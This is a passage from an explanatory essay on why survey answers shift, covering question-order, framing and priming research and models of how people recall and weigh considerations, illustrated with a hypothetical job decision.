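| Aid to the Contras | Cuba | 9.0 | 19.4 |
| Aid to the Contras | Vietnam | 9.1 | 19.1 |

People who agreed more with the earlier questions moved about twice as far. Smith says this contradicts the researchers, who generally reported no such pattern. But in the sentence he quotes, they wrote only that the effect didn't depend on people's initial opinion of the target issue, such as welfare itself. His table instead sorts people by their answers to the surrounding questions.

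If people moved only to be consistent with what they had just said, those who disagreed with the earlier statements should not have moved in the same direction as those who agreed. Those who disagreed did move that way, though less far, which suggests that the subject of the earlier questions also had some effect. The larger shift among those who agreed could come from a wish to be consistent, or from recall, since a question about government responsibility can only remind people of beliefs in favour of it if they hold some.

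In 1986, the carryover effects on answers about abortion and welfare were clearest when the earlier questions were scattered, and a block of them sometimes had no effect or the reverse effect. Tourangeau and Rasinski used this difference to distinguish recall from interpretation. In 1989, however, the effects were especially large when the earlier questions came in a block just before the target question. That makes sense if recent thoughts are the most accessible, but it means that researchers can no longer use the spacing of the questions to tell recall from interpretation.

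In the other study, *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, 1,174 people answered questions on six issues, each after two related or two unrelated questions. The related questions affected answers more among people who said their beliefs about the issue were both mixed and important to them. When people explained their answers in their own words, their replies also suggested that the related questions may have changed how they thought about the issue.

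Zaller and Feldman's theory also implies that reminders matter most to people with mixed considerations. The effect may be larger when people consider the issue important, because someone who has hardly thought about an issue has few considerations for a reminder to bring to mind. In 1988, Tourangeau and Rasinski expected people involved in an issue to be less affected, because they would search their memories more thoroughly. The later result suggests that involvement does little to reduce the effect on people whose beliefs conflict.

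Smith found a similar pattern in other surveys but interpreted it differently. In one, people were less likely to express a great deal of confidence in major companies after responding to six gloomy statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. The share expressing that much confidence fell from 33 to 10 percent among those who agreed with exactly three statements, but only from 12 to 6 percent among those who agreed with all six, and it rose among those who agreed with none. Smith suspected that many people in the middle group had no real attitude, as Converse would have said, but he found hardly any signs that they were less educated or less interested. They may have had mixed feelings instead. However, the groups were small, with only about 90 people from the middle group answering each version of the survey.

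### Whether weak attitudes move most

Survey researchers had long assumed that small changes to a questionnaire mainly affect people who don't care about an issue or aren't sure what they think. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this in 27 experiments, most of which compared random halves of national US telephone samples. After giving an opinion, people said how strongly they felt, how certain they were, or how much the issue mattered to their vote.

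The experiments gave little support to the assumption that people with weaker attitudes are more affected by how a question is asked. Some experiments used two of these measures, so there were 31 comparisons. People with weaker attitudes moved more in 15 of them and less in 16, and the average difference was close to zero. In one experiment, asking whether the country should "forbid" speeches against democracy, instead of whether it should "allow" them, shifted answers by about 22 points among people with strong feelings and not at all among the rest. The one clear exception was that people with weaker attitudes were much more likely to choose a middle option, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same as they are now", when an interviewer offered it.

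Only five of the experiments changed the order of questions, and four of those used the birth-defect question about abortion. In the first of these, in August 1979, asking that question earlier lowered support for abortion in the married woman's case by 28 points among people who found the issue difficult to decide and, as expected, by less among those who were very certain (10 points). Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment three times, and the corresponding drops were 18 and 15 points, 12 and 8, and 22 and 25. They attributed the first result to chance.

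This appears to conflict with the 1989 finding in two ways. Krosnick and Schuman found that importance made no reliable difference, while the carryover study found the largest effects among people who called the issue important. Also, people who find abortion "a difficult issue" sound like people with mixed feelings, yet they did not reliably move further than others.

The conflict over importance is easier to explain. The carryover study singled out people whose beliefs were important *and* mixed, whereas Krosnick and Schuman grouped together everyone who cared about an issue. Suppose half of the people who care are torn and move by 20 points, while the other half are firmly on one side and don't move. On average, people who care then move by 10 points. If people who don't care also move by about 10, importance will seem irrelevant, even though the people who move most are those who both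 care and are torn.

That explanation doesn't work as well for their measure of difficulty, which is closer to ambivalence. But people can also find an issue difficult because they know little about it, and they would then have few beliefs for a question to bring to mind. There could also still be a real difference, because people with weaker attitudes moved 2.8 points more on average across the five question-order experiments, and the statistics Krosnick and Schuman give imply a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

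More basically, the earlier questions may have affected answers without changing what people recalled. As Smith's figures suggest, the birth-defect question may change how people read the next question or what they compare it with, which could happen even to someone with firm views. In the fifth question-order experiment, more people said that Japan should be allowed to restrict American goods if they had just been asked whether the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese ones. Many of them probably felt that the same rule ought to apply to both countries. A norm of fairness, rather than a change in recall, may also explain the well-known experiment on communist reporters, in which support for letting them work in the United States rose from 37 to 73 percent after a question about American reporters in communist countries (or from roughly half to nearly three-quarters in the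 version that Tourangeau and Rasinski describe).

Krosnick and Schuman similarly concluded from their results as a whole that different changes to a questionnaire probably work through different psychological processes, and that no single trait would identify the people easily swayed by all of them. They had tested only strength of feeling, importance and certainty, and left open whether other measures of a firm attitude would have done better.

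If the carryover study is right, leading questions could sway Nadia even though the decision matters so much to her. She has thought about the job for weeks and still has strong reasons on both sides, so she resembles the people who were most influenced by just two related questions.

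## The case for stable attitudes behind unstable answers

Nadia's two answers about the job don't prove that she has no settled view of it. She may have one that her friends' questions measure badly, or one she formed weeks ago for reasons she has since forgotten. She may also have cared more about how she came across than about reporting her view. Asking her to reflect would have a different effect in each case.

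### Correcting for unreliable questions

Zaller compares measurement error to a bathroom scale that randomly reads 20 to 30 pounds too high or too low. People who step on it twice will seem to have gained or lost weight even if they haven't. Two weighings aren't enough to tell the scale's error from a real change, but three weighings of many people are, and Achen's correction relies on this.

In a simplified version, each answer is a person's true attitude plus a random error. The errors in different interviews are unrelated, and the question is equally reliable each time. The correlation between the answers in two rounds of interviews is then the reliability of the question multiplied by the correlation between people's true attitudes in those rounds. If attitudes gradually drift, more drift will build up between the first and third rounds than between the first and second, but the error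 will be no larger. This gives a formula for reliability:

Reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second rounds, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.45, the reliability is also 0.45, and true attitudes correlate perfectly from one round to the next, since 0.45 / 0.45 = 1. If r₁₃ is only 0.30 and the other two stay at 0.45, the reliability is about 0.68, and true attitudes correlate at about 0.67 from one round to the next.

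Converse had found the first pattern and attributed it to random answering, but the same numbers would also appear if people's attitudes never changed but their answers contained a lot of error.

If Achen is right, a reflection question adds another noisy measurement of Nadia's attitude without changing it. Whoever asks the questions would have little power over her. Asking more questions would help measure her attitude, because she would misread some in one direction and some in the other, and these errors would tend to cancel out.

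Some instability does look like trouble with the answer scale. Zaller examines a question about government services that the National Election Studies put to the same 1,352 people in 1990 and 1992, with answers on a seven-point scale. Only 22 percent chose the same point twice, but another 32 percent moved while staying on the same side or near the middle. As he says, nobody carries around a stored attitude of "I am a 6". The other answers are harder to explain this way. About 17 percent of people gave opinions that pointed in different directions, 21 percent had an opinion in only one year, and 7 percent had none in either.

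Achen proposed a way to tell whether unstable answers came from the questions or from the people. If a question is hard to answer, politically sophisticated people should struggle with it too, whereas confusion or weak attitudes should mainly affect the less sophisticated. He found that sophistication made almost no difference, which suggested that the questions were the source. The later studies that found steadier answers among well-informed people also found plenty of randomness in those answers. On the services question, the ratio of stable to unstable opinions was much higher among the best informed than among the least informed. This suggests that both explanations are partly right.

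### Why averaging many questions helps

Someone with an unreliable scale can get a better estimate of her weight by averaging many readings. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) similarly averaged each American survey respondent's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. These averages were far more stable from one interview to the next than answers to single questions. Their stability rose steadily as more questions were added, and could approach that of party loyalty.

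To see why, let A be the variance in true attitudes between people, and E the variance of the error in a single answer. Averaging k questions with unrelated errors divides the error variance by k. If nobody's attitude changes, the correlation between the averages from two interviews is:

r = A / (A + E/k)

If one question gives a correlation of 0.40, five questions give 0.77, ten give 0.87 and twenty give 0.93. The attitudes are equally stable in every case, and only the measurement improves.

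This looks like strong evidence for Achen, but the sampling theory predicts the same result. Suppose each question makes a person draw n considerations at random from an unchanged store. Then k questions produce kn draws. With B and W standing, as before, for the variance between people's stores and within one person's store, the correlation is:

r = B / (B + W/(kn))

Replacing B with A and W/n with E gives the previous formula. Achen's "true attitude" corresponds to the average of the store, and his "error" to chance variation in what is drawn from it. Because the formulas match, the rising correlation can't show which theory is right, however many questions researchers average.

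The theories might have different implications for questions asked in a block. If the considerations raised by one question carry over to the next, ten questions in a row amount to fewer than ten independent draws, so averaging the answers should help less than the formula implies. But people may also carry a misreading from one question to the next, so it would be hard to tell the theories apart even this way.

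The result is still evidence against the view that most people answer at random, because averaging random answers would not produce a stable opinion. Zaller accepts that people's attitudes are much more stable and coherent than single questions suggest. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that researchers have overstated the public's instability and incoherence. But Freeder and colleagues describe the 2008 finding more narrowly, as evidence of stable opinions "at least in broad 'issue domains'". A person can consistently favour bigger government and still change her mind about a housing bill. Similarly, twenty questions about Nadia's appetite for adventure might give a very reliable score, but she would still have to decide about this particular job and her parents.

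Statistical corrections can also remove the ambivalence that is in dispute. Zaller makes this complaint about a study by the political scientist Paul Goren, who found that, after correction, poorly informed people connected their general values to policies about as well as the best informed. Goren corrected for all random variation in people's answers, whatever its cause. If less informed people answer more randomly because they are more ambivalent, his correction removes their ambivalence along with the error. When Zaller reran two of the tests with the same correction for everyone, the connection was about 60 percent stronger in the best-informed third than in the least-informed third.

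Achen's theory has more difficulty with the effects of earlier questions. Random error can make individuals change their answers, but it can't explain why an earlier question roughly doubled support for letting communist reporters into the country. Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error" is little more than a name for unexplained variation. A defender of Achen could reply that an earlier question changes how people interpret a vague one, as apparently happened with the Monetary Control Bill. That is reasonable, but such errors push many people in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove them, and whoever chose the questions would still have some power over the answers.

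### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

People sometimes know what they think of a film long after they have forgotten the plot. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, use a distinction that explains how this can happen. In a memory-based judgement, a person recalls information and forms a view when she needs one. In an on-line judgement, she forms a view as the information arrives and stores the result. She is more likely to judge on-line if she already expects to need an opinion.

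Political scientists call the stored result a **running tally**. For example, Nadia has three video calls with a prospective boss. He is friendly in the first (+1), brushes aside a question in the second (−2), and praises her work warmly in the third (+3). Her tally goes from 1 to −1 to 2. A month later she still rather likes him, even though the only incident she can remember, when he brushed aside her question, is a reason to dislike him.

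When asked a reflection question about the boss, Nadia should therefore recall a verdict she has already reached. If the questioner then asks why she likes him, she may struggle to answer. That wouldn't mean her opinion is baseless, since she formed it from all three calls and now remembers only one. If the questioner persuades her to set the verdict aside and form a new one from what she remembers, her new opinion could be less well informed.

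Lodge, McGraw and Stroh (1989), in *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, tested the idea by having people read about the policy positions of a fictional congressman. The "on-line" judgement people formed as they read predicted their later evaluation of him better than the favourable and unfavourable information they could remember. Their memories were also a poor record of what they had read, partly because stereotypes distorted them.

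This is a serious challenge to the sampling theory because it concerns the step from memory to opinion. Zaller and Feldman replied that even the strongest supporters of on-line processing had found it only in judgements of people, not of policies. This didn't surprise them, because surveys cover too many issues, most of them too obscure and many-sided, for people to keep a tally on each. But they were sympathetic to the idea and expected that models of political attitudes would eventually have to include some form of it. The match between remarks and answers in their pilot study doesn't show which theory is right, because someone who remembers a verdict can also think of reasons to fit it.

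Later research made it less clear that people judge politicians and policies in different ways. Lodge and Taber (2005), in *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues*, found that the names of issues, like those of politicians, could set off an automatic positive or negative feeling, especially in people with strong attitudes. A quick feeling about "gun control" is a sign that a person has evaluated it before, but it doesn't show that she updated that evaluation with every argument she heard. Redlawsk (2001), in *You Must Remember This*, simulated an election campaign in which information about several candidates came and went, and found that what people remembered about the candidates helped to predict their votes. So people seem to have some stored evaluations of issues, and to use memory when they judge candidates.

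Nadia has known for weeks that she must decide about the job, so she is much more likely to have a running tally than someone a pollster surprises with a question about an obscure bill. But her answers on Monday and Sunday differ too much to come from one unchanged tally. She may have firm verdicts on her boss, the salary and leaving her parents, and still not have combined them. Each verdict would then act as a consideration, and her answer would depend on which ones came to mind, as in the sampling theory.

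### Opinions that leaders cannot easily shape

Zaller's 1992 book explained how people pick up positions from politicians they trust. He came to think that it had neglected views that politicians have to work around, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He also borrows Converse's idea of an issue public, a group who feel strongly about one narrow subject and may care little about the rest of politics.

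Abortion is his most detailed example. He quotes figures from Achen and Larry Bartels, who compared the same people's views in 1982 and 1997. The respondents' attitudes to abortion in the two years correlated at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 for party loyalty. Of 935 people, nine had no opinion on abortion in 1982 and twelve had none in 1997, and no one was in both groups. During the 1990s, as the parties took clearer positions, some well-informed people who cared about the issue changed party rather than their views. Others adopted their party's view, so leaders had some influence even on this issue.

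A single earlier question moved answers on abortion a long way in those experiments, which asked about one difficult case, a married woman who wants no more children. People can keep roughly the same place between the strictest and most permissive views for fifteen years and still be unsure about a case near the limit of what they would allow. A questioner could then sway their answer about that case without much affecting their general position.

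People with a commitment like this mainly respond to a reflection question by justifying their view. When a friend asks a woman who has opposed abortion since 1982 to think about the issue, she explains why she opposes it rather than weighing a balanced sample of reasons. Partisans who have merely adopted their party's line may defend it in the same way with the party's arguments, though apparently with less at stake. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller describes such opinions as perhaps "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands". A person's ability to give fluent reasons for an opinion is therefore weak evidence that they will act on it.

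People can also have commitments that may not appear in polls but are likely to matter later, often at the next election. The political scientist V. O. Key called these latent opinions. In 1963, President Kennedy told a friendly journalist that America couldn't hold on in Vietnam, but that voters wouldn't re-elect him if he gave it up to the communists. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment to Vietnam.

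Zaller finds a similar gap before the Iraq War. In September 2002, 79 percent of Americans told Gallup they would favour an invasion if the United Nations supported it, but only 38 percent would if the United States had to invade alone. Even so, many Democrats in Congress who had doubts about unilateral war voted to authorise it, apparently because they expected voters to punish them if Republicans called them weak.

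This evidence is indirect, because it shows what politicians feared, and politicians can be wrong about voters. An opinion that no poll can detect is also difficult to disprove. Polls about defending Saudi Arabia give more direct evidence that people can't always report in advance how they will react. In 1988, 18 percent of Americans said they would send troops if Iran attacked Saudi Arabia. In 1990, after Iraq had invaded neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75 percent favoured sending troops to protect Saudi Arabia from Iraq. The sampling theory can explain this change too, since the invasion gave people new considerations and filled the news with them. But under either explanation, however long people had reflected in 1988, they probably wouldn't have arrived at the opinion they held in 1990.

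Nadia may face the same problem. She can sincerely say today that she would cope with being abroad if her mother became ill, but she and her questioner may only learn whether she would if it happens.

### Answers as things people do

All these theories treat an answer as a report, however inaccurate, of something in the mind. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a draft from Ohio State University, instead treats answers as speech acts, a term from the philosophy of J. L. Austin. Austin pointed out that people use words to promise, greet and offend as well as to describe. He distinguished between the words themselves, what the speaker means to do with them, and the effect they have. If Nadia tells her manager that she will probably take the job abroad, she may be asking for a pay rise. She could say the same words to her mother as a warning, and to a friend as a plain prediction.

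The draft describes cases in which people seem to be doing something other than reporting what they did. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans told researchers that they had voted in person, although official records showed that they had voted by post. Some people also claim to have voted when they haven't, and they tend to resemble real voters, for instance in having a college degree. Forgetfulness wouldn't produce that pattern. They more likely know they are supposed to vote and want to present themselves as people who do.

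The speech-act view therefore implies that a reflection question can prompt a performance. Nadia may present herself as ambitious to a careers counsellor and as a devoted daughter to her aunt. Her answers would differ even if the same considerations came to mind both times. The stable part is the kind of person she wants others to see, or her sense of what each listener expects. More questions from the same person wouldn't necessarily bring her closer to a private opinion, because she might keep up the same performance.

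When people answer factual questions in ways that flatter their party, it is often hard to tell whether they believe what they say. Some researchers think they know better and are cheering for their side. Others think the question brings party loyalty to mind and people sincerely answer from whatever occurs to them, much as Zaller and Feldman would expect. Researchers have tried paying people for correct answers. If partisan differences shrink, people may have stopped cheering, but the payment may also have given them a reason to search their memories for something other than their party's view.

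How a questioner behaves can also affect how firmly people hold to their answers. Velez and Liu (2025) asked people about beliefs that mattered to them, then used AI language models to write counter-arguments. People held their beliefs more firmly after rude and confrontational counter-arguments, but not after polite ones. People who feel insulted may be defending themselves as much as the belief, and a mechanical account of memory leaves that out.

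The speech-act view's weakness is that it can explain almost any answer. A person who changes her answer may be doing something different with it, and one who repeats it may be keeping up appearances. Unlike Achen's model or Zaller and Feldman's, the view gives no figure for how often answers should change. Even according to the draft, reporting what is in one's mind is almost certainly the most important thing people do in surveys. The draft also suggests that people may come to hold a belief because they have expressed it. Nadia, for example, may talk herself into going if she plays the ambitious candidate for long enough.

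## Whether questions change what comes to mind or how much it counts

A careers counsellor asks Nadia how her parents would cope if she took the job abroad, and she leaves the meeting less keen to go. The question may have reminded her of her parents, as Zaller and Feldman would expect. Or she may already have had them in mind, and taken the question as a sign that she should give them more weight. Or the counsellor may have told her something new, that the clinic in her parents' town was about to close.

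The belief-sampling model averages beliefs as if they all counted equally, so it has no place for a question that makes one of them count for more. A weighted average does:

Answer = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

As before, each w is a belief's weight and each s is its value. In the table, Nadia's reasons keep their earlier values (salary +3, boredom +2, parents −3), and the clinic's closure has an assumed value of −2.

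| What the question does | What Nadia has in mind beforehand | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of her parents | Salary, boredom | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Makes her parents count double | Salary, boredom, parents | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Tells her about the clinic | Salary, boredom, parents | 0.67 | 0 |

Nadia moves towards staying in every row, and someone who saw only her answers couldn't tell which of these had happened. But the counsellor's control over the result differs from row to row.

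The counsellor chooses which subject to remind Nadia of, but the thoughts it brings up are her own. If her parents have been urging her to go, the same question will make her keener on the job. A reminder has no effect if she was already thinking of her parents, and it can only bring up what is already in her memory.

The counsellor can make a consideration count for more only if Nadia trusts that counsellors ask about what matters, and she may not. But this influence doesn't depend on gaps in her memory. Even with all her reasons written on a card in front of her, she could give one more weight because the counsellor had asked about it.

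New information gives the counsellor the most control over which way Nadia's opinion moves, because the counsellor can pick a fact that favours one side. Nadia can check the fact, or reject it if she distrusts the counsellor. If she accepts it, it stays in her store after the meeting.

A question can even give people new information about themselves. Schwarz and Bohner (2001), in *The Construction of Attitudes*, describe a 1975 experiment in which people ticked statements about their religious behaviour. Some saw statements such as "I sometimes go to church", and others saw statements such as "I frequently go to church". The "sometimes" group ticked more statements, because most people do most things sometimes, and then described themselves as more religious. They had inferred how religious they were from the number of statements they ticked, which depended on the wording.

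### A Klan rally as free speech or as disorder

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) provides the best-known evidence that weight matters more than recall. Participants watched one of two local television reports about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, produced the same result.

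Zaller and Feldman would say that the framing in the report on disorder persuades people by bringing thoughts of disorder to mind. Nelson and colleagues tested that explanation by measuring accessibility directly, using response latency, the time a person takes to respond (Scheufele, 2000). If a report has made public order easier to think of, people should respond faster to things connected with it. The researchers also measured how important people thought the competing values were.

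The reports changed how important public order seemed, and that change helped explain the difference in tolerance. They did not change how easily free speech came to mind relative to public order. According to Scheufele, perceived importance accounted for most of the framing effect in the statistical analysis, and accessibility accounted for only a small part.

This is awkward for a pure sampling theory, but the evidence has two limits. First, almost any report about a Klan rally is likely to make people think of both free speech and trouble in the streets. If both were already easy to recall, a frame could do little to make either easier. The result therefore shows that weight can matter when people have the main considerations in mind, but it is weaker evidence about issues on which they would otherwise overlook something. Second, the researchers randomly assigned the news reports, but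 not how important people thought public order was. Someone who has decided against the rally may then call public order important to justify the decision, just as people in Zaller and Feldman's pilot study may have found reasons for answers they had already given.

*More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (2008) proposes a model in which framing works through two processes, and its experimental results suggest that the process depends on the person. One would expect this if some people already know the considerations in a frame and others are meeting them for the first time.

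### What news coverage does to judgements of presidents

In a related effect that political scientists call **priming**, news about an issue leads people to judge politicians more by how they handle that issue. Suppose a voter rates a president 9 out of 10 on war and 3 on the economy. If the two count equally, the overall rating is 6. If war counts three times as much, the overall rating rises to (3 × 9 + 3) / 4 = 7.5, even though the voter thinks no better of the president on either subject.

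In two experiments reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder found that viewers gave more weight to problems featured prominently in the evening news when evaluating the president's performance. Krosnick and Brannon found a similar effect outside the laboratory in *The Impact of the Gulf War on the Ingredients of Presidential Evaluations* (1993). After the constant coverage of the war with Iraq in early 1991, Americans based their assessments of President George H. W. Bush more on how they thought he had handled the war.

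Researchers at first usually explained priming by accessibility. In 2000, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick tested this explanation by measuring accessibility as well as opinions. News coverage made beliefs about an issue more accessible, but the extra accessibility did not produce priming. Priming appeared mainly among people who knew a lot about politics and trusted the news media. Miller and Krosnick concluded that these people had inferred from the coverage that the issue was important for the country, and then given it more weight.

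Their result changes our view of who is easily influenced. If priming worked through recall alone, trust should make no difference, since a newsreader people distrust can remind them of crime just as well as one they trust. If it works through inference, the people most affected are those who treat the choice of stories as expert advice. That may be quite reasonable, at least if the editors really do choose stories for their importance. A client who assumes that a careers counsellor asks about what usually matters reasons the same way.

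Two other experiments give this explanation some support. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, showed 274 people frames about a Klan rally and varied the source. The frames influenced people who identified strongly with an ideology only when the source shared that ideology, although the results were mixed when people saw competing frames. *Media Priming of Presidential and Group Evaluations* reports several priming effects on ratings of President Clinton, with political knowledge and trust in the media among the factors involved, but none on ratings of feminists in any condition. Simple recall doesn't obviously explain why priming affected ratings of Clinton but not of feminists. But people may have had firmer views of feminists, or seen less connection between feminists and the issues in the news.

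### Priming that may really be learning

Gabriel Lenz raised a more basic objection in his 2009 paper *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*. Researchers usually infer priming when people's views on an issue match their views of a politician more closely after a burst of coverage of that issue. But the match can also improve because people learn where the politician stands and then adopt the same position.

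In a hypothetical election, candidates A and B have 100 supporters each. Both groups split evenly on a plan to change state pensions, so knowing a voter's view of the plan doesn't help predict her vote. During the campaign, people learn that A is in favour and B is against. Twenty of A's supporters switch to favouring the plan, and twenty of B's switch to opposing it. Now 70 of the 100 people who favour the plan support A, and 70 of the 100 who oppose it support B. Pensions appear to have become a major reason for people's votes, but nobody has changed their vote or given pensions any more weight.

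Researchers can tell these apart if they know what people thought about pensions before the campaign. If coverage makes pensions count for more, people's earlier views should increasingly predict which candidate they support. Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to re-examine four cases that others had presented as priming, and found little evidence of it. Instead, people had often adopted their preferred side's position once they learned it.

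Lenz's work doesn't show that priming never happens. He studied politicians, whose supporters can adopt their views, and most issues in the news are old enough that many people have already decided how much they matter. An experiment that randomly assigns news stories can avoid his objection if it measures people's views on the issue beforehand. But his argument also applies outside elections. If Nadia talks to a counsellor who asks about little except salary, and afterwards she talks mostly about salary herself, the questions may have changed what she recalls or how she weighs it. She may also have inferred that the counsellor thinks she should go, and adopted that view and the reasons for it.

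### When a reminder pushes the other way

Even when a question works as a reminder, it can shift a judgement in either direction. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless developed the **inclusion/exclusion model** to explain why. When people judge something, they form a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with. If they include a recalled item in their picture of the thing, their judgement moves towards the item (assimilation). If they exclude the item and use it as the standard, their judgement moves away from it (contrast).

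Schwarz and Bohner illustrate this with Colin Powell, a widely admired American general. In one version of an experiment, people were asked which party Powell had recently joined. The answer was the Republican Party, so they counted him as part of it and rated the party more favourably than people who were asked nothing about him. In another version, people were asked which party had invited him to be its presidential candidate, an offer he had declined. They also thought of Powell, but as someone outside the party, and they rated it less favourably than people who were asked nothing about him.

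People seem to consider why an item came to mind, whether it is typical of what they are judging, and whether the other person wants to hear about it. They normally assume that it came to mind because it relates to the topic, but if they notice an irrelevant reason, such as an earlier question, they tend to leave it out. An item that fails any of these tests is likely to become a standard of comparison instead.

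The effect also shrinks as more things come to mind. Suppose someone rates how trustworthy American politicians are from 1 to 10, and thinks of Richard Nixon, whom she gives a 1, and one other politician, whom she gives a 5. The average is 3. If she thinks of Nixon and nine politicians who each get a 5, the average is 4.6. This supports the hope that asking about more subjects would weaken the influence of any one question, as long as the other questions bring different things to mind.

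Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai tested several of these ideas together in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991). They asked people in Germany how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with life as a whole. The table shows how closely the two answers were correlated.

| What came before the question about life as a whole | Correlation |
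|---|---|
| Nothing, because the question about marriage came afterwards | 0.32 |
| The question about marriage | 0.67 |
| The question about marriage, after an introduction that presented the two questions as a pair | 0.18 |
| Questions about work, leisure and marriage | 0.46 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other. Satisfaction with marriage accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in satisfaction with life when people answered about life first, and about 45 percent when they answered about marriage first. People asked about marriage first tended to include it when they judged their lives, so happily married people reported a better life and unhappily married people a worse one. To make people sound happier by asking about marriage first, an interviewer would have needed to know whose marriage was going well.

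The third row is the most informative for the dispute over recall. Everyone in that group had just thought about their marriage, like the group in the row above, so it should have come to mind as easily. But people in this group were told in the introduction that they would answer one question about their marriage and one about life in general. People don't usually want to hear the same thing twice in conversation, so the group apparently took the second question to mean the rest of their life. When the researchers asked about life "aside from" marriage, the correlation was similarly low, at 0.20. People can therefore have a consideration in mind and still leave it out of their answer.

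The jump from 0.32 to 0.67 has not proved typical. In 2005, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the results of studies that varied the order of questions about satisfaction, and found that order usually made much less difference. They concluded that life satisfaction depends mostly on information that comes to mind regardless of what the interviewer has just asked. The 1991 experiment is better evidence of how a reminder can work than of how much a single question usually changes answers.

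### Competing frames and how long they last

Most of these experiments gave people only one frame, but people usually hear more than one side in politics and in most personal decisions. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman first asked one group of people which arguments seemed strong. They then showed other people different combinations of arguments, including some for and against limiting a city's growth. Strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. A weak argument had little effect even when repeated, and it could backfire when shown next to a strong argument for the other side.

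Accessibility alone can't explain this, because repeating a weak argument should make it easier to recall. People also seem to judge whether a consideration should count. Chong and Druckman suggest that people are more likely to do this when they meet competing arguments or care about getting the answer right.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman again found that opposing messages cancelled out if people received them together. But when days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Suppose each message moves opinion by 10 points and loses half of its effect every ten days. If two opposing messages arrive ten days apart, the first has only 5 points of effect left when the second arrives, so opinion ends up 5 points towards the second message.

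The exceptions were people who evaluated the messages carefully as they arrived. They held steadier opinions and gave more weight to the earlier messages, which fits the idea of a running tally. A counsellor who asks Nadia for her current view after every question may therefore give the early questions a more lasting influence than one who waits until the end.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the effects of a single frame fade. In Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's 2003 experiments, the effects of newspaper frames had disappeared ten days later, and they disappeared immediately when people discussed the issue in a group that had seen both frames. In 2011, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese measured framing effects at several points up to two weeks after people read a news story, and found them surprisingly persistent, especially among people with moderate political knowledge. The subjects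 and frames were different, which may explain the disagreement. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's 2022 meta-analysis of more than a hundred framing experiments found medium-sized effects on political attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour.

### Separating a reminder from a hint

These findings weaken the claim that whoever brings a consideration to mind determines the resulting view. To determine Nadia's view with a reminder, a counsellor would have to raise something she would otherwise have missed, know which way it points for her, and get her to count it as part of the decision. The reminder would also work only if nobody raised a strong opposing reason before she decided. The counsellor has more influence if Nadia takes the questions as expert advice about what matters, and helping her remember all her other reasons wouldn't remove that influence.

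Nobody can say how much each route contributes while researchers measure accessibility and importance only after changing both at once. A better experiment would recruit people who face a similar decision, such as whether to move away for work. In a first session, they would list all their reasons and rate how strongly each one counts. In a second session, a random half would answer a question about their parents and the rest would answer an irrelevant question. The researchers would also vary two other things at random:

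- Half of the people would see their full list of reasons on the screen while deciding, so that they didn't need reminding of anything.
- Half would learn that an experienced counsellor had chosen their question, and half that a computer had picked it by lottery.

If the question about parents works as a reminder, its effect should largely disappear when people can see their list, whoever chose the question. If it works as a hint about importance, the effect should remain when people can see the list but shrink when they know that a lottery chose the question. To test for new information, the researchers could tell a random half of another group a true and relevant fact, then a week later ask the whole group a question that contains it. The fact should have less effect on people who already knew it. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show which effects last.

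Suppose the question moves opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the list removes that effect completely. The researchers would need about 3,100 people in the main part of the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to watch for a side effect of the lottery. People who know that the lottery made them think of their parents may deliberately set the thought aside, as the inclusion/exclusion model implies, and give their parents less weight than if nobody had mentioned them.

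## Whether repeated questioning gives a more representative sample

A longer conversation would probably have brought more of Nadia's considerations to mind on both Monday and Sunday. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, her answers would then have depended less on luck, as long as every consideration was equally likely to come to mind.

Under that assumption, samples differ from the store only through **noise**, chance variation from one sample to the next. But questions can also create **slant**, a systematic difference between the samples and the store. Noise and slant change differently as the samples grow.

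### Why more draws do not remove slant

In a made-up example, Omar's town is considering closing its centre to cars. He holds ten equally strong considerations on the plan, six in favour and four against, so his store is 60 percent in favour. A neighbour who owns a shop in the centre asks him about deliveries, parking and bus fares, and these questions make each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each favourable one. The four opposing considerations then carry the weight of eight against the six favourable ones, so each time Omar draws a consideration, the chance that it favours the plan is 6/14, or 3/7.

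Suppose he takes the side that most of his draws support. The table gives the chance that he ends up in favour.

| Number of draws | Without the neighbour's questions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 3 | 65% | 39% |
| 9 | 73% | 33% |
| 99 | 98% | 8% |

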